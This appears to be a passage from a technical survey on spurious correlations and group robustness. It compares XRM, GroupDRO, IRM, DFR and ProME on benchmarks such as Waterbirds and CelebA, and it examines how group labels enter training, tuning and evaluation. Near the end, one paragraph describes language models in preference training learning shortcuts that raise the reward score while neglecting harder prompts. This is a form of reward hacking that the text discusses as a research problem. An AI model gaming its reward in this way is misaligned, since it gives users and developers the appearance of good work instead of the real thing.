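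A better test of the optimiser would use the true colours to build the majority/minority split. Huang and colleagues did this on their variant of ColoredMNIST, and IRM came close to the best achievable performance.

### Labels that suit one optimiser and not another

Supplying the same group labels to every optimiser is fair only if the labels suit them all. XRM's results on ColoredMNIST show that this condition can fail badly. Pezeshki and colleagues trained models with GroupDRO and two simpler methods, reweighting and subsampling, using either human labels or labels from XRM. Reweighting gives each group the same total weight, and subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

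| Dataset | GroupDRO, human | GroupDRO, XRM | Reweighting, human | Reweighting, XRM | Subsampling, human | Subsampling, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 88.1% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 87.1% | 77.7% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 89.1% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| MNLI | 73.4% | 72.1% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 52.4% | 72.0% |
| CivilComments | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 44.6% |
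| ColoredMNIST | 10.1% | 69.7% | 10.3% | 69.4% | 9.9% | 65.2% |
| MetaShift | 80.3% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| ImageNetBG | 78.2% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

On ColoredMNIST, all three methods scored about 10% with human labels and 65% to 70% with XRM's. Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that XRM found environments "conducive of stronger generalization than the ones originally proposed by humans". That is true for these three methods, but the original environments were proposed for IRM, which reached 65.5% with them.

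The paper's appendix explains the failure. The human labels mark the two original environments in both the training and the validation data. Pezeshki and colleagues presumably combined these environments with the class labels, as they do with XRM's. Each of the resulting groups then contains a mixture of colours:

| Group | Accuracy of the colour rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Label 0, 80% environment | 80% | 75% |
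| Label 1, 80% environment | 80% | 75% |
| Label 0, 90% environment | 90% | 75% |
| Label 1, 90% environment | 90% | 75% |

Colour predicts the label better than shape in every group, so GroupDRO does not favour shape. Choosing the settings by worst-group validation accuracy does not help, because the validation groups have the same correlations. Reweighting and subsampling change almost nothing, because the four groups are about equal in size. All three methods therefore learn to use colour, which predicts the correct label for 10% of test examples.

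XRM's environments come close to the majority/minority split. Combined with the class labels, they give the four groups of label and colour, and with these groups GroupDRO learns to use shape. Reweighting and subsampling also work because they remove the relation between colour and label. If XRM's groups are exact, subsampling keeps only 30% of the training images, which may explain its lower score.

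IRM does far better than GroupDRO in a comparison that uses only the original environments, but GroupDRO does better with the four groups of label and colour, even though both sets of labels are correct.

Using the same information for every optimiser, but dividing the training data differently for each, can make the comparison fairer. A researcher who knows the true colour of every training image can build the majority/minority split for IRM and the four groups for GroupDRO. This compares each optimiser on a division that suits it, although the researcher has to decide which division that is.

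XRM's advantage also disappears when the ground-truth group labels mark the relevant distinction. Pezeshki and colleagues tested GroupDRO on images with a digit in the top half and another object in the bottom half, using ground-truth labels that recorded whether the digit matched the class.

| Object in the bottom half | ERM | GroupDRO, true labels | GroupDRO, XRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 50.7% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
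| Car or truck | 48.3% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The inferred labels were about as good as the true ones in both cases. The 60-point advantage on ColoredMNIST is therefore evidence about the original environments and how well they suit GroupDRO. It does not show that inferred labels are generally better than true ones.

### XRM on other benchmarks

Pezeshki and colleagues also report GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments, four datasets that papers in this field often use together. The averages given in the text are 67.3% with class labels alone, 80.6% with human labels and 80.4% with XRM's labels. Averaging the individual results gives 67.7%, 80.5% and 80.4%. In both sets of figures, XRM's labels worked almost as well as the human ones for GroupDRO.

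The average over all seven datasets is 70.1% with human labels and 78.1% with XRM's, but ColoredMNIST accounts for the whole difference. Without it, the averages are 80.1% and 79.5%.

The same paper tests XRM on five datasets from DomainBed. The optimiser is CORAL, which trains the network to produce features with a similar distribution in every environment. Each environment is the test environment once, while the network trains on the others. The table gives the average accuracy over test environments, with the lowest in brackets.

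| Dataset | ERM | CORAL, human labels | CORAL, XRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0% (64.9%) | 77.9% (65.0%) | 77.7% (66.2%) |
| PACS | 83.4% (72.6%) | 85.0% (77.7%) | 83.8% (77.3%) |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% (52.3%) | 67.7% (53.6%) | 67.0% (53.9%) |
| TerraIncognita | 47.0% (34.6%) | 48.5% (37.2%) | 49.6% (38.0%) |
| DomainNet | 31.7% (9.3%) | 42.0% (13.3%) | 35.9% (11.6%) |

Pezeshki and colleagues call the results with XRM's labels comparable to those with human labels. This holds on four of the datasets, but on DomainNet, XRM's labels gave only about 40% of the improvement in average accuracy that the human labels gave. One reason may be that XRM always divides the data into two environments, whereas the human labels divide the DomainNet training data into five.

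These scores alone do not show that the division caused the improvement, because CORAL differs from ERM in its training objective as well as its use of labels. The PACS results include a control for this, in which environments were assigned randomly. With these random environments, CORAL scored 71.6% in the worst test environment, slightly below ERM's 72.6%. It scored 77.3% with XRM's labels and 77.7% with human labels. The improvement therefore came from how the data was divided, even though XRM's environments often did not match the recorded styles.

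CORAL does not test whether a feature's relation to the label is stable, so these results are weak evidence about how IRM would perform with XRM's environments.

### When the network cannot learn the invariant feature

Comparing with true labels can also show that neither the division nor the optimiser is the main problem. Joshi and colleagues introduced SpuCo, a Python package for running such comparisons. SpuCo's documentation lists group inference and robust training as separate stages, and users can replace the first with labels they already have.

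Joshi and colleagues used a range of methods to train networks on Waterbirds, starting first from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then from random weights. They also built a larger dataset, SpuCoAnimals, from ImageNet photographs. Its 42,000 training images show landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors, with 20 typical images for each atypical one.

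The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group balancing draws equally from every group in each batch. SPARE clusters the outputs of a reference model early in training and then balances the clusters. A range covers runs that differ in data augmentation and, for ERM, early stopping.

| Method | True group labels in training | Waterbirds, pretrained | Waterbirds, from scratch | SpuCoAnimals, from scratch |
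|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 65.7–80.1% | 10.3–23.5% | 9.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.1% | 15.7% | 11.8% |
| EIIL with GroupDRO | No | 83.5% | 45.5% | 12.9% |
| SPARE | No | 91.6% | 50.6% | 31.2% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 85.7% | 50.7% | 36.7% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 87.5–88.1% | 50.6–50.8% | 41.1–49.1% |

On Waterbirds, no method trained from scratch did noticeably better than chance (50% for two classes), even with true groups. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images and the difficulty of telling the two kinds of bird apart. In the equation above, this kind of loss would be part of the loss with true labels, although a different optimiser would probably not remove it.

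With the pretrained network, the same methods reached 86% to 88%. Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes the usual evaluation hard to interpret. The network may have learned to recognise birds during pretraining, in which case the optimiser only has to give more weight to existing features. Comparing optimisers on pretrained Waterbirds may therefore not show which one is best at learning a new invariant feature.

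EIIL trains GroupDRO on its inferred environments, so GroupDRO with true labels is its natural oracle. EIIL trailed this oracle by 2.2 points on pretrained Waterbirds and by 23.8 points on SpuCoAnimals, which is large enough to train a model on from scratch. The appendix leaves it unclear whether EIIL's GroupDRO stage used the oracle's learning rate and weight penalty on Waterbirds, so part of the gap there may come from different settings.

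The "true" groups of SpuCoAnimals also came from a model. Joshi and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, to label each photograph's background as, for example, grass or lake. They applied confidence thresholds, but some labels are probably still wrong, and these errors would also add to the loss with "true" labels.

Comparing GroupDRO with group balancing is a cleaner test of two optimisers, because both had the true group labels and, on Waterbirds, the same hyperparameters. Group balancing did better on both datasets, except when the network was trained from scratch on Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to how GroupDRO changes its weights. Balanced batches repeat the minority images so often that the network soon fits them, and their training loss falls. GroupDRO then shifts weight to the majority groups, where the spurious feature predicts the label.

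That ranking may not hold in other setups. With human labels, Pezeshki and colleagues found GroupDRO slightly worse than reweighting on Waterbirds but 5.7 points better on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues found GroupDRO better than balanced sampling on both. A general ranking of two optimisers needs several results with true labels, because each result supports a claim only about a particular setup.

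The later version of the SpuCo paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), adds the SpuCoSun dataset and benchmarks eight methods. It focuses on spurious features that networks learn more slowly and on data with more classes and groups.

### Optimisers that tolerate wrong labels

Inferred labels always contain some errors, so the optimiser that performs best with true labels may not perform best with inferred ones. An optimiser that does slightly worse with true labels but is less affected by label errors could be the better choice, and a comparison that uses only true labels would not show this.

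Joshi and colleagues have some evidence of such a difference from SpuCoMNIST, a digit dataset with five classes and five background colours. Each class has its own colour in 99.5% of its images. They gave a small share of the training images the wrong class label and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Share of wrong class labels | GroupDRO | Group balancing | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
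| 0.01% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| 0.1% | 56.9% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

Even a label error rate of 0.1% matters, because the mislabelled images end up in the minority groups. When an image from the majority group of one class is mislabelled, it keeps its colour, so it appears to be a minority image of another class. Minority images make up only 0.5% of the data, so about one in six apparent minority images would have the wrong label.

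When the class labels had no errors, the three methods were within 2 points of each other. With 0.1% errors, GroupDRO was more than 7 points behind the other two. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GroupDRO learns the wrong class for the mislabelled images because it raises the weight of the whole minority group, whereas Just Train Twice overfits individual examples. The experiment is only an indirect test of tolerance to inferred groups, because wrong class labels also give the network wrong information about the task.

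XRM's results provide a more direct test, since the class labels stay correct and only the source of the environments changes. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO, reweighting and subsampling scored between 86.5% and 87.3% with human labels. With XRM's labels, they scored 88.1%, 82.0% and 77.7%. A comparison using only human labels would not have shown that these optimisers differ by up to 10.4 points with inferred labels.

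One possible reason is that subsampling relies more strictly on group sizes than GroupDRO does. With the true groups of Waterbirds, subsampling keeps 56 images from each group, or 224 in total. If an inferred minority group also contains majority images, subsampling keeps some of those in place of real minority images, and the background may still help to predict the label. GroupDRO can partly adjust because it weights groups by their loss rather than their number of images.

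Training every optimiser on every source of labels would answer the objection. Pezeshki and colleagues come close to this by testing ERM and three group-based optimisers, each with class labels, human labels and XRM's labels. In SpuCo's published results, by contrast, each inference method has only its own optimiser: EIIL uses GroupDRO, Just Train Twice uses repeated examples and SPARE uses balanced sampling. SPARE beat GroupDRO with true labels on Waterbirds when the model was pretrained, but these results cannot show how much of its lead came from the clusters and how much from the sampling.

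A crossed experiment can also show that such a question has no single answer. Suppose someone replaces subsampling on XRM's labels with GroupDRO on human labels for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rises from 77.7% to 86.5%, a gain of 8.8 points. The share of this gain that comes from the labels depends on the order of the changes:

| Order of changes | Effect of the labels | Effect of the optimiser |
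|---|---|---|
| Labels first, then optimiser | +9.4 | −0.6 |
| Optimiser first, then labels | −1.6 | +10.4 |

Whichever change is made first, better labels or the better optimiser, seems to account for the whole improvement, because the gain from each depends on whether the other has already been made. A comparison with true labels measures only the effect of changing the optimiser once the labels have already changed, which here is −0.6 points.

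Averages can hide these interactions. Over the six datasets other than ColoredMNIST, switching from human to XRM labels lowered accuracy by an average of about half a point for GroupDRO, 1.9 points for reweighting and just over 3 points for subsampling. But the subsampling average includes a gain of 19.6 points on MNLI and a loss of 26.5 points on CivilComments. With human labels on MNLI, subsampling's accuracy varied by 25.8 points between runs, so some runs probably collapsed.

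XRM's crossed comparison is also flawed because changing the source of the labels changes the validation labels as well as the training labels. ERM ignores group labels in training, yet it scored 74.0% on CivilComments with human validation labels and 64.7% with XRM's. Isolating the effect of the training labels would require using the same validation labels in every run.

A fuller design would include several discovery methods. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) presents a suitable one, GIC, which infers the spurious attribute by comparing the training data with a second dataset in which the groups have different proportions. Other invariant learning methods can then train on the inferred groups. The design would also need random labels as a control, and labels with known error rates to measure how quickly each optimiser gets worse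 as the error rate rises.

Neither XRM's crossed results nor SpuCo's benchmark includes IRM. IRM would also need labels in a different form from GroupDRO's, with both classes in every environment. The existing crossed results therefore apply to GroupDRO and methods that balance groups, and don't show whether IRM is more or less robust to inferred environments than those methods are.

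## Tuning and evaluating with few or no group labels

The comparisons in the previous section mainly varied the labels that a method received for training. True labels can also affect an experiment at other points, and descriptions of a method often leave these out. There are four main uses:

1. Training the model, as when GroupDRO groups the training examples by their labels.
2. Choosing the hyperparameters and the stopping time, such as the number of epochs for a reference model.
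3. Choosing the final model from several trained networks or saved checkpoints.
4. Scoring the test, since worst-group accuracy requires the group of every test example.

A method described as needing no group labels may still use them for tuning or evaluation. Scoring a benchmark requires them, and this does no harm if the test score does not influence any earlier choice. But if they are used to choose settings or models, anyone applying the method to a new dataset would need group labels for it too.

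ERM never uses groups in training, so it shows how much group labels in the validation data can matter. Pezeshki and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings and kept the one, along with the stopping time, that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they had no group labels, they used worst-class accuracy instead. Adding human group labels to the validation data raised ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 67.2% to 74.0% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 72.0% on MNLI, but made no difference on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, ERM then did as well as GroupDRO, which scored 73.8% with human labels in both training and validation.

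### Removing the validation labels

Pezeshki and colleagues also compared discovery methods with and without human group labels in the validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. AFR (automatic feature reweighting) trains a network briefly, then refits its last layer with more weight on the examples the network got wrong. BAM (bias amplification) gives each training example an extra trainable variable to absorb spurious correlations that the network learns early.

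| Method | Human validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO, human training labels | Yes | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Learning from Failure | Yes | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% | 68.9% |
| EIIL | Yes | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 76.2% |
| AFR | Yes | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 78.6% |
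| ERM | No | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 56.9% |
| EIIL | No | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% | – | – |
| Just Train Twice | No | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| BAM | No | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| XRM with GroupDRO | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |

Without group labels for validation, EIIL's score fell by 14.2 points on Waterbirds and 36.1 on CelebA, and Just Train Twice's fell by 15.5 and 32.8. Without these labels, EIIL scored below ERM on all three datasets for which the table has an EIIL result, and Just Train Twice scored below ERM on three of four.

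Without validation group labels, Just Train Twice's average accuracy on CelebA rose from 88.0% to 95.9%, while its worst-group accuracy fell from 81.1% to 48.3%. EIIL's average accuracy also rose, from 89.5% to 95.7%. Blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, so errors on them barely affect the average. Choosing settings by average accuracy therefore tends to favour a model that still relies on gender, which may explain the drop in worst-group accuracy.

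In the strongest result for XRM, XRM with GroupDRO came within 0.1 points on average of GroupDRO with human group labels, although it used no such labels before the test, even to choose its settings.

The comparison with other discovery methods is less exact because Pezeshki and colleagues copied many of the rows from other papers, including all those for EIIL, Just Train Twice and BAM. They also copied a row for ERM with validation labels, which gives 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, whereas their own runs of the same method scored 66.4% and 55.1%.

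Other papers differ even more. For ERM without group labels on Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues list 63.3%, while *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 74.9%. For EIIL with validation labels on the same dataset, the two papers list 87.3% and 78.7%. A lead of a few points between copied results is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. The losses of more than 30 points on CelebA are too large to dismiss on these grounds, but their exact size is uncertain.

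Among methods without validation labels, BAM is second best, 0.6 points behind XRM on average. Pezeshki and colleagues write that Just Train Twice is second, but its 58.9% is below both BAM and ERM (63.9%). XRM's lead over BAM comes mainly from CelebA, where XRM scores 9.0 points higher. On CivilComments, BAM scores 7.1 points higher than XRM. It also scores 5.5 points higher there than GroupDRO with true labels, which may reflect a difference in the experimental setup.

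Pezeshki and colleagues ran another discovery method, Learning to Split, on Waterbirds, varying its stopping rule and the assumed ratio of group sizes while keeping the GroupDRO stage fixed. Worst-group accuracy varied by as much as 7 points in either direction. One run of Learning to Split took about 20 hours, compared with 10 minutes for XRM, so trying many settings would be slow even with labels to choose between them.

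### Retraining the last layer

People who have a validation set with group labels can do more with it than choose settings. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed using such data to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the rest of the network frozen. With $\theta(x)$ for the frozen features and $h$ for the new last layer, Wang and colleagues write the objective as

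$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(h(\theta(x_i)),y_i\big)+\gamma\|h\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the set of groups, $n_g$ is the number of labelled examples in group $g$, and $\gamma$ sets a penalty on large weights. Every group counts equally, however few examples it contains. The method does not infer environments or retrain the whole network.

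Pezeshki and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to discovery methods that need labelled validation data. They cite Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues' *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) as evidence that a small labelled set is enough for state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy. If so, inferring environments for the training set may be an inefficient use of the labels.

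The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. If its groups have the same proportions as those in the test set, about 133 of these images show waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. A method that uses group labels only from the validation set may therefore have more labelled examples of this group than GroupDRO has in training.

Wang and colleagues measured the value of these images by refitting only the last layer of a trained network on group-balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with the training images and 92.5% with the validation images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, it was 87.6% with the training images and 89.4% with the validation images. The small number of minority training images probably explains much of the gap on Waterbirds. The network had also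 been trained on the training images, so its features may separate them too easily for the refitted layer to learn which features work on new images.

Wang and colleagues list results by how each method uses group labels, which makes last-layer retraining easier to compare with discovery methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of these methods. The results come from earlier papers, except for ProME's.

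| Method | Use of human group labels before the test | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with GroupDRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% | 83.1% |
| EIIL | Validation: selection | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.0% | 76.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation: selection | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% | 79.0% |
| AFR | Validation: selection | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% | 80.4% |
| DFR | Validation: fitting and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 83.8% |
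| ProME | Validation: fitting and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| GroupDRO | Training: fitting; validation: selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 83.4% |

DFR scored higher than EIIL, Just Train Twice and AFR on all three datasets. Its average was slightly higher than GroupDRO's, although GroupDRO used group labels for the whole training set. DFR with the same labelled data is therefore the right baseline for any method that uses group labels in validation. If such a method were compared only with ERM, readers would attribute to environment discovery a gain that retraining the last layer might match or exceed.

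Unlike DFR, XRM needs no group labels for validation, so it can be useful to someone who has none, even if DFR scores higher. In these results, XRM's average was only 0.7 points lower.

DFR still requires someone to know which attribute is spurious and label it, and a last layer retrained on data balanced for one spurious attribute may still rely on others. Retraining this layer only changes how the network combines its existing features. On Waterbirds, methods that trained from scratch did no better than chance on the worst group even with true group labels, so retraining the last layer of such a network would probably not help much.

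### How ProME chooses a model

ProME combines environment discovery with last-layer retraining. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy before retraining can discard a network with useful features but a poor last layer. Their method retrains the last layer of each candidate before choosing:

1. Train a network with ERM for a few epochs, classifying each image by whether its features are closer to the average for one class or the other.
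2. Compute a margin for each training image, defined as its similarity to the average of its own class minus its similarity to the average of the other class.
3. Put the images with margins up to the median in one environment and the rest in the other.
4. Continue training with the IRMv1 penalty and a penalty on differences in loss between the two environments.
5. Save several checkpoints, including the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.
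6. Freeze each checkpoint, fit a new last layer on the validation set with DFR, and keep the combination with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

The first four steps use class labels but no group labels. Steps 5 and 6 use group labels to save a candidate, fit the last layer, set its penalty $\gamma$ and choose the final combination. Wang and colleagues state these uses, so describing ProME as working without training-group labels is accurate, but a reader could easily take that description to mean that ProME needs no group labels before the test.

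The final step fits and ranks the last layers on the same validation examples. Five-fold cross-validation sets $\gamma$, but the last layer is then refitted on the full validation set before the ranking. A candidate whose last layer overfits these examples could therefore rank too high. This may lead to a worse choice of model, but it does not bias the test score, because the test images are separate. Holding out part of the labelled data for the ranking would avoid the problem but leave fewer minority examples for fitting.

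ProME's results on Waterbirds suggest that last-layer retraining accounts for most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. Wang and colleagues changed one part of the first stage at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after retraining. The "frozen reference" variant computes margins from a separate network, and the "loss" variant divides the images by their loss instead of their margin.

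| Variant | Before retraining the last layer | After retraining and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from the network in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Loss from the network in training | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margin, no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Margin from a frozen reference | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The variants differed by 12.2 points before retraining and by 1.25 points afterwards, which is less than the variation between runs for some variants. On CivilComments, the range narrowed from 9.98 points to 0.34.

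The variant without a penalty is close to ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining, because splitting at the median makes the environments equal in size, and averaging their losses then gives almost the same objective as ERM. It did as well as the version with inferred environments and an invariance penalty. The penalty improved the original last layer by about 6 points, but replacing that layer with a new one removed the gain.

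The median split may also be poorly suited to Waterbirds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images are in the minority, so at most 10% of the low-margin half can be minority images, even if the margins rank every image perfectly. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the images in the low-margin environment conflict with the background correlation. This figure can't describe the training set, so it probably comes from the more balanced test images. It shows that margins contain information about the groups, but not that the training environments are close to the majority/minority split.

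In one comparison of margins with losses on Waterbirds, the margin version scored 90.3% and the loss version 86.8%, but the margin version used true background labels to balance the class averages. In the comparison above, where neither version used those labels, dividing the images by loss did slightly better.

Choosing between several retrained checkpoints helped on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 86.9% with a single checkpoint to 89.3% with checkpoints saved at fixed times and 89.9% with randomly chosen ones. This gain comes from using group labels to select a model, and the same selection could be applied to checkpoints from ordinary ERM training.

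The lead over DFR is therefore uncertain. On Waterbirds, ProME averaged 93.1% over three runs but 92.5% over ten, slightly below the 92.9% listed for DFR. Most of ProME's lead in the overall average comes from CivilComments, where it scored 8.6 points higher than DFR. Running DFR on ordinary networks with the same candidate checkpoints and labelled data would show how much of that lead comes from the inferred environments.

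### Choosing settings without group labels

The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues sorts examples into easy and hard branches and needs a rule for when to stop adding branches. The rule uses a substitute for worst-group accuracy. It groups the validation examples by the branch that the network predicts for them after the first split, then takes the accuracy in the worst branch. A deeper tree is acceptable if

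$$\text{new score}\ \geq\ p^\star-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}},$$

where $p^\star$ is the best score so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of examples in the worst branch. For example, if the best score is 90% and the worst branch has 100 examples, the tolerance is 5.9 points and a deeper tree needs at least 84.1%. With 400 examples, the tolerance falls to 2.9 points. If a deeper tree fails the test, training stops and the tree with the highest score becomes the final model. Garg and colleagues also use this substitute score to tune the hyperparameters.

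The substitute differs from true worst-group accuracy even when the branches match the groups well. Each branch predicts a single class, so its accuracy is the share of examples sent to it that belong to that class. True worst-group accuracy is the share of the worst group's examples that the model classifies correctly.

The substitute can differ greatly from true worst-group accuracy, as an invented example with the group sizes of the Waterbirds test set shows. Suppose the network sends all 2,255 landbirds on land to the easy landbird branch, along with 40% of the 642 waterbirds on land, and makes no other errors. Accuracy in that branch is 2,255 out of 2,512, or 89.8%, while accuracy on waterbirds on land is 60%. The substitute could still be useful for choosing settings if it ranks models in the right order. Garg and colleagues report that it tracks true worst-group accuracy closely on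 their benchmarks, but they warn that it can fall faster than the true score and stop the tree too early.

With this rule, the tree reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without using group labels before testing. The paper's results table marks whether each method uses group labels in training and in validation. Just Train Twice and DFR get the same marks, although Just Train Twice uses validation group labels only to choose settings, while DFR also uses them to fit the last layer. Wang and colleagues distinguish these uses by putting selection and fitting in separate categories.

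Rules that use no group labels still have to be tested on datasets that have them. For example, the evidence for XRM's rule of counting changed labels comes from Waterbirds, where the settings with the most changed labels led to 87.3% in one search over learning rates and weight penalties. This is a reasonable test, and XRM still runs without group labels. But someone whose dataset has no group labels has to assume that the rule also works there.

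Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, gives an example of a substitute score that can lead to the wrong choice. The score, called a certificate, estimates how much information about the class remains after removing the part that the background could account for, with most weight on the groups where little remains. Adding a penalty that favours a higher certificate gave these results on Waterbirds, with a frozen feature extractor:

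| Training | Certificate | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.198 | 55.7% |
| ERM with the penalty | 0.399 | 56.3% |
| GroupDRO | 0.233 | 67.3% |
| GroupDRO with the penalty | 0.614 | 69.4% |

The certificate doubled for ERM, but worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. These results do not test selection without group labels, because both the penalty and the selection rule use them. The penalty is computed for each labelled group. The selection rule keeps the models within 2 points of the best worst-group validation accuracy, then picks the one with the largest certificate.

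Without that first step, model selection went wrong in a separate experiment. Mansouri searched for a subpopulation with little remaining information, using class labels and the difference between the words "water" and "land" in CLIP's representation, but no background annotations. In a later set of runs, selecting models after training raised the subpopulation's information score but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. In every run, the selected penalty weight also had the lowest validation loss, so minimising validation loss, which needs only class labels, would have led to the same poor choice.

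### When nobody has recorded the groups

Researchers can withhold a benchmark's group labels until the final test, but many datasets have no group labels. Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to one such dataset, CIFAR-10, which has no recorded environments. The plane and deer images that XRM's networks classified correctly were typical, such as planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, while the misclassified images were less typical. People can see from these images that background colour may be a spurious feature, but they cannot calculate worst-group accuracy from the images alone.

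Someone who already suspects a particular feature can change it and see whether the prediction changes. Mansouri did this on Waterbirds by cutting out birds and pasting them onto new backgrounds. For waterbirds that originally appeared on water, a network trained with ERM scored 92.0% on the original images, 93.2% on new water backgrounds and 40.6% on land backgrounds. The score did not fall on new water backgrounds, so cutting and pasting did not cause the errors on land. The test does not need natural images of waterbirds on land, but the tester must know what to change and be able to change it without altering the correct label.

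The same test also checks the certificate. When Mansouri trained the whole network with the penalty, the certificate rose from 0.289 to 0.330. Changing the background lowered accuracy by 52.9 points with the penalty and 52.6 with ERM, so the network relied on the background about as much despite the higher certificate.

Training language models on human preferences is a harder case. In the usual approach, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn shortcuts that raise the score on easy prompts while neglecting harder ones. Nobody has a complete list of these shortcuts, and the examples have no labels showing which shortcut applies.

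Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, infer groups during alignment training. Their method divides the data so that the model's performance differs as much as possible between groups, then trains the model to do well on the harder group. It also lets the model change more on hard examples and limits optimisation on easy ones. Like EIIL, the method searches for a revealing division, but it bases the division on differences in performance rather than on a known spurious attribute.

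Experiments of this kind can measure whether training is stable, how the reward differs between the inferred groups, and whether people or another model prefer the new responses on unfamiliar prompts. These measurements can show that the complete method works better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but not whether the inferred groups match a real difference in the data, such as prompts where a shortcut works and prompts where it fails. A harder group might instead contain ambiguous requests, rare topics or prompts that the reward model scores badly.

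Without true group labels, nobody can calculate worst-group accuracy or train an oracle for comparison. The losses from poor discovery and poor optimisation therefore can't be separated as they can on Waterbirds. A smaller reward gap between the inferred groups is not enough to show that a method worked, because the reward model may depend on the same shortcut as the language model.

Two controls could narrow down the explanation. Training on random groups of the same sizes would show whether the inferred division matters. Researchers could also add an artificial shortcut, such as a phrase that raises the reward on most prompts but not on a recorded minority. They could then check whether the method finds that minority and compare its results with those from training on the recorded groups. Success would be evidence that the method can find such a shortcut, although unknown shortcuts in real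 preference data might be harder to find.
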